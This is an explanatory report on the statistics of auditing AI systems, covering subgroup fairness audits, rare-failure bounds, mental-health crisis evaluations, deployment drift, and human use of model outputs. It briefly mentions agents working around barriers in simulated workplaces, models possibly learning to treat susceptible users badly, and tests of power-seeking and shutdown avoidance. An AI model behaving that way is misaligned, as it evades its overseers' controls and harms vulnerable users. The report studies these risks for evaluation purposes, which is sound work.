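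The auditor therefore needs to find a description of a subgroup that predicts the decisions better than chance. Computer scientists call this problem weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule of an allowed kind that beats chance whenever one exists, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem) on every data set, even for simple rules that join attributes with "and". No efficient audit can therefore guarantee that it will find every badly treated subgroup.

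This is a worst-case result, but the same theory implies that an auditor can use whatever learning methods work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions as the auditor on a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They trained useful classifiers with roughly equal false-positive rates across a very large class of subgroups.

In such an audit, finding a badly treated subgroup is more conclusive than finding none. Anyone can check a reported subgroup by counting, but if the regression finds none, a better method might still find one.

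The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods often equalize outcomes for each attribute separately but leave substantial fairness violations for combinations of attributes.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured the effect in commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled each person by sex and skin type, and ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. The results are error rates for those products at that time.

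| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Unlike the invented hiring rule, these products would have looked uneven in a simpler audit. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. But an auditor who stopped there would have estimated the error rate for darker-skinned women at about half its real level. Face++ was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other subgroup, yet it got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong.

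The photographs from the African parliaments varied more in quality, which could have explained some of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African photographs, which were about as sharp as the European ones and included many lighter-skinned people. All of Microsoft's errors on these photographs were on darker-skinned women.

The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test. Microsoft's 6.3% is an average weighted by each subgroup's share of the photographs:

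0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3

Buolamwini and Gebru also examined IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose designers had aimed for geographic diversity. Only 4.4% of the people in it were darker women, and 59.4% were lighter men. With Microsoft's error rates unchanged and IJB-A's mix of people, the average becomes

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 = 2.2

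The product now looks almost three times as accurate, although its error rate for darker women hasn't changed. (Its actual error rate on IJB-A would probably be higher than 2.2%, because those photographs were less uniform.) The failure rate in a safety evaluation likewise depends on the mix of prompts, so a tester can lower it by adding easy prompts, without changing the model.

### What a clean test can rule out

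Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use and the model handles all of them safely. This is evidence that the model is usually safe, but it could still fail on many other prompts.

Let p be the chance that the model fails on a randomly drawn prompt. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The question is how large p can be before a clean result becomes a surprise, which by convention means a chance below 5%:

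(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model doesn't fail on any of 1,000 test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, which is 3 divided by the number of prompts (the "rule of three"). At that rate, 100 million messages would contain about 300,000 failures.

| Clean prompts in the test | Highest failure rate consistent with it | Failures in 100 million messages at that rate |
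|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 10 |

These are upper limits and not forecasts. The true number of failures may be zero in every row.

The same arithmetic gives the chance of catching a failure whose rate is known. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

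of including one. A tester would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance. A service that handles 100 million conversations would meanwhile produce about ten such failures, and nobody could fairly say that the earlier test had gone wrong.

The rule of three can also understate the failure rate, because it assumes that the prompts come from the same mix as real use, that they are independent, and that the grader catches every failure. A thousand rewordings of twenty questions don't count as 1,000 independent prompts. Tests that experts write by hand are usually small as well. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. A model that passed all 300 could still fail in 1% of role plays like them. That figure wouldn't apply to ordinary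 conversations, because the clinicians chose what went into the test.

### Users in crisis

Conversations that may involve a mental health crisis are rare but very important inputs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some people fall into both groups.

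ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that the percentages meant about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied OpenAI's 2025 share to 900 million users in August 2026 and got 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal intent. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users. If the 2025 shares still held, the two groups would number about 700,000 and 1.5 million, but the shares may well have changed along with the users.

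All of these numbers are rough because it is hard to count rare things with an imperfect detector. Suppose 100 out of a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.01% of messages. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand would flag about 1,090 messages, so counting flags would overestimate the problem about elevenfold. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

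These rates also measure how often people are in distress, not how often the model's answers are harmful. Finding out how the model treats such people requires enough of their conversations, and a random sample contains very few. Ten thousand random messages would include, on average, five with signs of suicidal thinking (OpenAI's rate is 0.05% of messages) and one with signs of psychosis or mania. The model could respond terribly to all of these users and still pass a test on a random sample.

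OpenAI therefore also relies on its sets of difficult cases. On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 as compliant with the company's policies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On a similar set about psychosis, mania and related problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. Because the cases are so hard, multiplying the remaining 8% or 9% by a million users would not give the number of people who get a bad answer. OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant responses in real traffic fell by 65%, but that number can't be calculated from a percentage fall without a starting rate.

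Graders are another source of uncertainty. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate responses, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a later claim by OpenAI that newer models complied in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement on the same kind of test, though the rate in real use may differ. But a score of 99% can hardly be precise when experts disagree about a quarter of the answers, even if they may disagree mostly about borderline ones.

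Even "conversations about suicide" is a broad group. In mpathic's tests, Axios reports, models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Results were similar in Transluce's simulations. A model that responds badly to people who only hint at their risk would still get a good average on a test made up mostly of explicit statements. The average is even less informative if training on user approval teaches a model to identify the most susceptible users and treat them badly.

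OpenAI's new benchmark, MentalHealthBench, partly addresses this by going beyond emergencies. Of its 1,215 synthetic conversations, 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are of high severity and 28.3% are emergencies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Emergencies are far more common in the benchmark than in real traffic, which is sensible, because otherwise a benchmark of this size would have one or two. But the average score then applies to an artificial population, much like the balanced set of parliamentarians in *Gender Shades*. OpenAI's researchers also caution that the mix of topics doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT.

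### Languages with little traffic

People who write to a chatbot in a less common language are a small group of users, and their messages are a rare kind of input. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global, with growth across regions and languages, so a test that covers mostly English will represent a shrinking share of users.

The rule of three shows how little a mixed test can establish about any single language. Suppose 1% of a service's messages are in one language, and a tester draws 1,000 prompts in proportion to traffic and finds no failures. Only about ten of the prompts are in that language. The approximation 3/n is too crude for so few, but the exact equation gives

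p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Even if a model failed on a quarter of prompts in that language, the clean result would not be surprising. The model could have perfect safety training in English and almost none in that language.

Benchmarks with expert graders are too small to fix this. Diario TI reports that the specialists who worked on MentalHealthBench came from 22 countries and knew 19 languages. If OpenAI spread the benchmark's 1,215 conversations evenly over 19 languages, each would get about 64, and a model with a perfect score in one language could still have a failure rate of nearly 5% in it. For languages with few specialists, developers would probably have to rely on translated prompts and AI graders, and both could be worse in the same languages where the model is worse.

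OpenAI's 2025 rates for users in crisis combine all languages. If its detectors miss more cases in some languages, the company will undercount both the people in distress who use those languages and the bad answers they receive. The health-care algorithm missed sick patients with low costs in much the same way.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits that found differences between groups in systems built on language models. Commercial hate-speech detectors performed worse for LGBTQIA+ people and people with disabilities, and résumé and biography screeners showed bias by disability, gender and educational background. A tester who wants to know whether safety behavior varies by language has to sample enough cases in each language and report each language separately, as those audits did for groups of people.

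### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

A count of failures doesn't show how likely each prompt is to cause one. A model may answer two prompts safely, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses this difference to predict failures before any occur.

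A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the bad behavior. A tester can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behavior appears. Using the model's output probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write one particular harmful answer takes much less computation.

The forecast then concentrates on the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, the highest value observed is an estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest an estimate of Q(100). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, gives some reason to expect a regular pattern among the highest values in a large sample. Jones and colleagues assume one such pattern:

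−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They fit the constants C and k to the ten highest values in the test and use the formula to extend the pattern to larger n. In the following invented example, −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in n.

| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | test of 1,000 queries |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | test of 1,000 queries |
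| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 | forecast |

If the tester had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly not have seen the behavior. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that produces it about once in seven attempts.

The chance of at least one failure in use combines all the queries:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

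The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small sets to represent the evaluation and larger sets to represent real use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

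Over a wider range of set sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than that. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries rather than just the most dangerous ones.

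Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer, which is another proxy, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the researchers varied the instructions that set up the model's role. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The paper acknowledges that a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it would do in an actual task.

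The main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model violate it, and so do users who find new uses for a more capable model. The second assumption is that the ten most dangerous queries in the test show what the extremes look like. Suppose one real query in 5,000 belongs to a kind on which the model behaves much worse, such as questions in a particular language. A random test of 1,000 queries has about an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten highest values don't reflect the danger. The method can extrapolate to a rare failure only if the sample contains milder, related failures.

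The experiments also extended the forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think a larger extension would work, and going from 100,000 queries to billions doesn't require extrapolating much further. But nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale, because finding the true values would be too expensive. The forecasts are probably most useful as a warning, because a rising curve gives better reason to distrust a clean test result than a flat curve gives to trust it.

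### No list of dangerous inputs

A disparity auditor starts with the attributes listed in employment law, such as race, sex and religion. Their combinations can run into the millions, but a computer can generate them all. A chatbot evaluator has no comparable list of dangerous inputs. The input can be any text, after any conversation, with any set of tools, and nobody knows beforehand which features will matter.

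A list is valuable because it lets the tester sample each rare group separately. If a tester randomly collects 1,000 of the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, and the model handles them all safely, the failure rate among such messages is at most about 0.3%. In 100 million messages of all kinds, 50,000 would show these signs, so there would be at most about 150 failures among them. If the model instead passed a test on 1,000 ordinary messages, there could still be up to about 300,000 failures in the 100 million. Sampling the rare group separately therefore gives a limit 2,000 times lower for the same number of prompts.

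Developers' policies give testers a partial list of topics, such as self-harm, weapons and cyberattacks, and testers can sample inputs within each one. But the topic doesn't determine whether the model will fail. That may depend on the length of the conversation or on an error message from a tool, as with the agents that worked around barriers in OpenAI's simulated workplaces. After a failure, testers can easily name the relevant feature and add it to the list. This is a little like defining a group as the people whom a hiring program misjudged. The description is accurate, but it is useful only if it also predicts failures that testers haven't seen yet.

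Adversarial search, as in OpenAI's audits by AI agents, is the natural way to address this problem, because a searcher who learns from each response doesn't need a list of inputs to test. It might take a few hundred attempts to find a failure that random sampling would take millions to find. Similarly, an auditor can use a learning method to search directly for a badly treated subgroup instead of testing a million combinations of traits one by one.

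But a search can't show how often a failure occurs, as Hartmann and colleagues also note. If a searcher succeeds on the 400th attempt, 1 in 400 reflects the searcher's skill, not the rate among ordinary users. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in real use, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place or getting stuck on an unpromising line of attack.

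The missing frequency matters much more for accidents than for deliberate attacks. Frequency among ordinary prompts is almost irrelevant to attacks, because attackers also search for failures and can share whatever works. One reliable way around the safeguards may be enough. For accidents, such as a bad reply to a person who is only hinting at suicide, developers mostly need to know the frequency, because it determines how many people get hurt and which fault to fix first. A long record of unsuccessful searching is reassuring about attackers only if the searchers were at least as good as the attackers, and it provides very little evidence about accidents.

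Some methods choose their queries adaptively and still produce an estimate. Hartmann and colleagues built one to measure whether a model ranks cases less accurately for one group than for another. It keeps a set of small stand-in models whose outputs match all of the real model's answers so far, finds the two with the largest and smallest group differences, and queries the real model on the cases where those two disagree most. On a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, it needed 144 queries to estimate the difference to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's professions from their biographies, the numbers were 340 and 1,748. The advantage was much smaller for less precise estimates.

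This efficiency depends on having a list of labeled examples, though. The researchers started with about 50,000, each with the right answer and a group label. They were also estimating a difference in average performance, which a few hundred cases can reveal. A few hundred conversations are very unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Better access to the model may help more with rare failures than with averages. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of 1,650 small classifiers and found that more data and computing power improved estimates of the gap between two groups more than access to the classifiers' internals did. Jones's method, by contrast, gets most of its measurements that take little compute from output probabilities, which differ between a prompt that is nearly dangerous and one that is perfectly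 safe. A tester who sees only the text of the answers has to sample many answers to each prompt to tell the two apart.

Search and sampling work best in sequence. Once a search has found a failure, the tester can describe it, build a detector for it, and count how often it occurs in a large sample of real conversations or in a deployment simulation. The count will include the detector's false alarms, and even if it is zero in a million conversations, the failure could still occur up to three times per million.

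## What a one-time result says after release

Even a failure count from a million real conversations covers only one version of a model, one set of users and one period. If the developer rewrites the model's instructions the following week, or the service becomes popular in a new country, the old count may no longer apply. The gap C − B is the change in harm that comes from a later time or a different setting. Amsterdam has an unusually detailed record of such a gap in a disparity audit because it tested a welfare model both before and during a live trial.

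### Smart Check before and after it went live

Amsterdam wanted a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that probably contained errors. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank records or visit their home, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people than its caseworkers did and find more of the real errors. The city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which investigated the project together. Their findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

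The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. For its audit, the city chose a measure that spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly:

false positive share = applicants wrongly flagged in a group / all applicants in the group

According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. To get realistic results, the city had run the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities.

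The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between a migration background and a faulty application. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through it in a live pilot in 2023.

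| Who or what did the flagging | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with, so the training data had a far larger share of faulty applications than the real population. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of people flagged, but the low cut-off does not obviously explain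 why the bias changed direction.

An unchanged model can become unfair when its population changes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of the blameless applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B. In the test data, 75% of group A and 50% of group B are blameless:

group A: 0.75 × 20% = 15%

group B: 0.50 × 30% = 15%

The model passes at first, but if 90% of both groups are blameless a year later, the shares become 18% and 27%, even though the model treats each kind of applicant exactly as before. Nobody has established that this happened in Amsterdam. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Such a comparison might have shown whether the applicants had changed or the model had never been as fair as it looked.

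Chance may also have played a part. If 12.2% of 800 women and 10% of 800 men were wrongly flagged, the relative gap would be 22%, but the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. With rates of 36.6% and 30%, the relative gap would be the same, but the difference would be 2.8 standard errors. The city's project account, on openresearch.amsterdam, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. It also reports fewer false positives than under the old method, which differs from the journalists' account.

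Both accounts give the same reason for ending the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain there was no unintended discrimination. No sample of 1,600 applications could have provided that certainty. The decision also returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Still, the pilot served its purpose, because the city found a problem that its earlier audit had missed and stopped before the model screened many more people.

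### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Amsterdam kept the same model and got a different result. AI developers also change the model itself, sometimes without changing its name.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in a 32-step simulation of a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It was the first model to finish the simulation. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed to finish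 that simulation.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes isn't convincing. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. But other tests support the difference. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the newer checkpoint was much stronger. The earlier one was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people saw nothing special in Mythos Preview because they were looking at results for that earlier checkpoint, a different model with the same name.

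The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the partners received the newer checkpoint, which was the stronger one, and Epoch AI dates that release to April 7. AISI's first published result therefore understated what the partners' model could do from the day the result appeared. AISI did nothing wrong, since it tested the checkpoint it was given, but a reader who thought "Claude Mythos Preview" was a single system would have been too reassured by the result.

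### Changes within a single release

Misbehavior rates can also change while the same release is in service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked the models' replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and deceiving the user about tool use.

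The researchers compared how much each rate varied within one release with how much it changed between adjacent releases. For the median category, the variation within a release was larger. Above the 75th percentile, the change between releases was larger, so the most extreme changes came with a new model. A developer who measures a typical category only once, at release, may therefore miss more change over the following weeks than will occur when the next model is released.

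Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI made adjustments during these releases, including updates to its system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything). Some of the variation within a release may therefore come from these changes rather than from users. Some of it is probably random too. Under GPT-5.2, about 5 in 100,000 replies broke the self-harm policy, so in a weekly sample of 100,000 replies, chance alone could easily produce 3 in one week and 8 in another. The finding is good evidence that rates change after release, but it provides little evidence of the cause.

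### Three causes and what a retest can catch

A system's behavior can change because the developer changes the model, somebody changes its instructions or tools, or its users change. Repeating the original test works very differently in each case.

| What changed | Does repeating the original test catch it? | What should trigger a retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Yes, unless scores are already at the test's limit | Every new checkpoint, even under an old name |
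| Instructions, tools or computing budget | Only if the tester uses the new configuration | A new system prompt, tool, permission or budget |
| Users and their requests | No, because the test inputs are the same | A new market or product, a measured shift in requests, or a set date |

Changes to the model are the easiest to catch because the developer knows when it makes them. Developers usually skip retests because of the cost, but the short adaptive tests that recovered full benchmark scores from about ten questions would make it cheap to check every checkpoint. Developers could then run the full evaluation when a result is surprising.

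Changes to instructions and tools are easier to overlook because the model's files stay the same, but they can have large effects. The confirmation policy, for example, more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes in simulated office tasks. A larger computing budget can also make a model more capable. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and expected further gains beyond it. A customer who lets the model work for longer than the tester did is therefore using a more capable system. The developer may not know about these changes, because customers often write their own instructions and connect their own tools. In that case, the customer has to run the retest or at least tell the developer about the change.

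A tester needs new inputs to detect changes among users. Williams and colleagues list several reasons why requests may shift, including world events, new third-party tools and seasonal patterns. A school holiday, for example, might change the mix of requests without any decision by the company, so a developer has to monitor real traffic as well as its own changes.

This is the main argument of *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which proposes that auditors set a limit for each kind of violation and continuously estimate the risk that the system exceeds it. The estimate has to include uncertainty, because the correct answer about a case may arrive late or never.

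Frequent checks also create false alarms. Suppose a developer compares a misbehavior rate with its release value every week, and orders a retest whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. Even if nothing ever changes, and the weekly checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%

With a 0.1% significance level, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 5%, but the developer will take longer to notice a small, real increase. A sensitive trigger makes sense for severe harms, where a needless retest is a minor problem by comparison, and a stricter one makes sense for minor faults.

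Developers also need a way to fix the problems a retest finds. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers must correct a deployed system quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. Developers can instead go back to the previous version, restrict a tool or limit access while they investigate.

### The case for keeping a fixed test

A reasonable objection to retesting with new inputs is that if the prompts change every month, nobody can tell whether a new model is better or that month's prompts are easier. Comparing versions on equal terms requires a fixed test.

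The objection is right about comparing models, and a developer should keep a fixed test for that purpose. But the comparison says little about how harm is changing in use. In the following invented example, a developer runs two versions of a model on real prompts from two seasons and records the rate of harmful answers:

| | Spring prompts | Autumn prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.0% | 3.0% |
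| New version | 1.0% | 1.5% |

If spring users had the old version and autumn users have the new one, the rate in use fell by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. On the fixed spring prompts, it fell by half. Both results are correct, because the new version halved the rate and the change in prompts then raised it by half. To separate these effects, the developer needs to run the old version on the autumn prompts, which it can do as long as it keeps the old version.

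OpenAI's figures for hateful content show that results can improve greatly on a fixed test but not in real use. On OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers 15.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 gave them 5.7% of the time. In production, Williams and colleagues measured 38.0 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have had different users or instructions, or it may have improved mainly on the kind of prompt in the test.

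Keeping a test fixed is also harder than it sounds, because the grader has to stay the same as well as the prompts. OpenAI had to recompute GPT-5's old results after changing its graders. AISI caps one of its cyber test suites at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Newer models benefit more than older ones from a larger token budget, so the cap probably also understates the improvement from one model to the next. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test can't measure much further progress.

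### From a city pilot to a staged release

Like Amsterdam, developers can follow a passed audit with a limited live trial. They can improve on Amsterdam's trial by giving the new version to a random sample of users while the others keep the old one. The same kinds of people then use both versions in the same weeks, so a difference between them is due to the new version or its settings. Amsterdam gave up that comparison when it replaced its caseworkers with the model.

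AI developers also have far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 violations per 100,000 replies, a developer would need to grade roughly 500,000 replies from each version. A large chatbot service produces that many quickly, while Amsterdam collected fewer than 1,600 applications in its whole pilot. But the city's investigators could look into a flagged application and find out whether it deserved attention, while a chatbot developer usually has only a grader's opinion of the reply.

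A staged release works well for frequent, moderate harms that the developer can notice and reverse. It is a poor way to learn whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack, since a single early user might cause the damage. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators have to test the exact checkpoint before anyone outside the developer receives it, with at least the tools and computing budget that users will have.

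Published results need to state just as precisely what they cover. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use, with an end date of September 2023. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025. It still includes the pre-pilot statement that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it gives no results from the pilot.

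## Harm that depends on the setting of use

A prediction or recommendation does no harm until somebody acts on it. In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and a judge sees the estimate before deciding whether to release the defendant. An auditor can test every score without learning what the judge decides.

### Judges with risk scores

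In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen ran an online experiment on how people use risk scores. Participants read descriptions of defendants and estimated each one's risk, and some also saw a risk-assessment program's score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the program, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the program's. The scores also raised participants' estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. A disparity audit of the program couldn't have found this effect, because it arose from how people responded to the scores.

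In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright studied real bail decisions using court records from Kentucky. The state had made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override it. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the default more often than judges elsewhere, which would have widened the statewide racial gap even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. Some overrides may have had good reasons that Albright couldn't observe, because court records don't contain everything a judge sees.

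Suppose a program recommends release for 80% of Black and 80% of white defendants, and judges override 20% of those recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white ones. If judges never release anyone against the program's advice, the release rates are

Black defendants: 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%

white defendants: 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

An audit of the program finds an impact ratio of 1.0, and an audit of the court finds 64/72 = 0.89. An audit of the program can also overstate the disparity in the court's decisions, since judges who distrust a biased score might correct for it.

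Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). An analyst who wants a fair institution examines only the model and leaves out the people and rules that determine how its output is used. Kentucky's default is one such rule. If the state withdrew it, different people could be jailed on the same scores. They also warn that a tool designed for one setting can mislead or do harm in another.

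Raman and colleagues similarly distinguish model-level harms from harms at the level of the surrounding system. For example, speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is a fault in the model. If a court uses it for transcripts, the errors can enter the official record and affect the outcome of a case. How often this happens depends on whether anyone checks the transcript.

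Testing the model is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and any biased score it finds is a real problem. But a good result for the model can't show that the court using it treats people fairly.

### Medical advice with a person in the loop

Like the judges, members of the public who ask a chatbot for medical advice decide what to do with its answer, but they also decide what to tell it. In a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices matter (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*).

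Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems, such as a sudden severe headache or gallstones. Each participant imagined being the patient, named the medical conditions that might be relevant, and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

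They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Mentioned in a conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

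Participants also failed to use some of the correct answers the models gave them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

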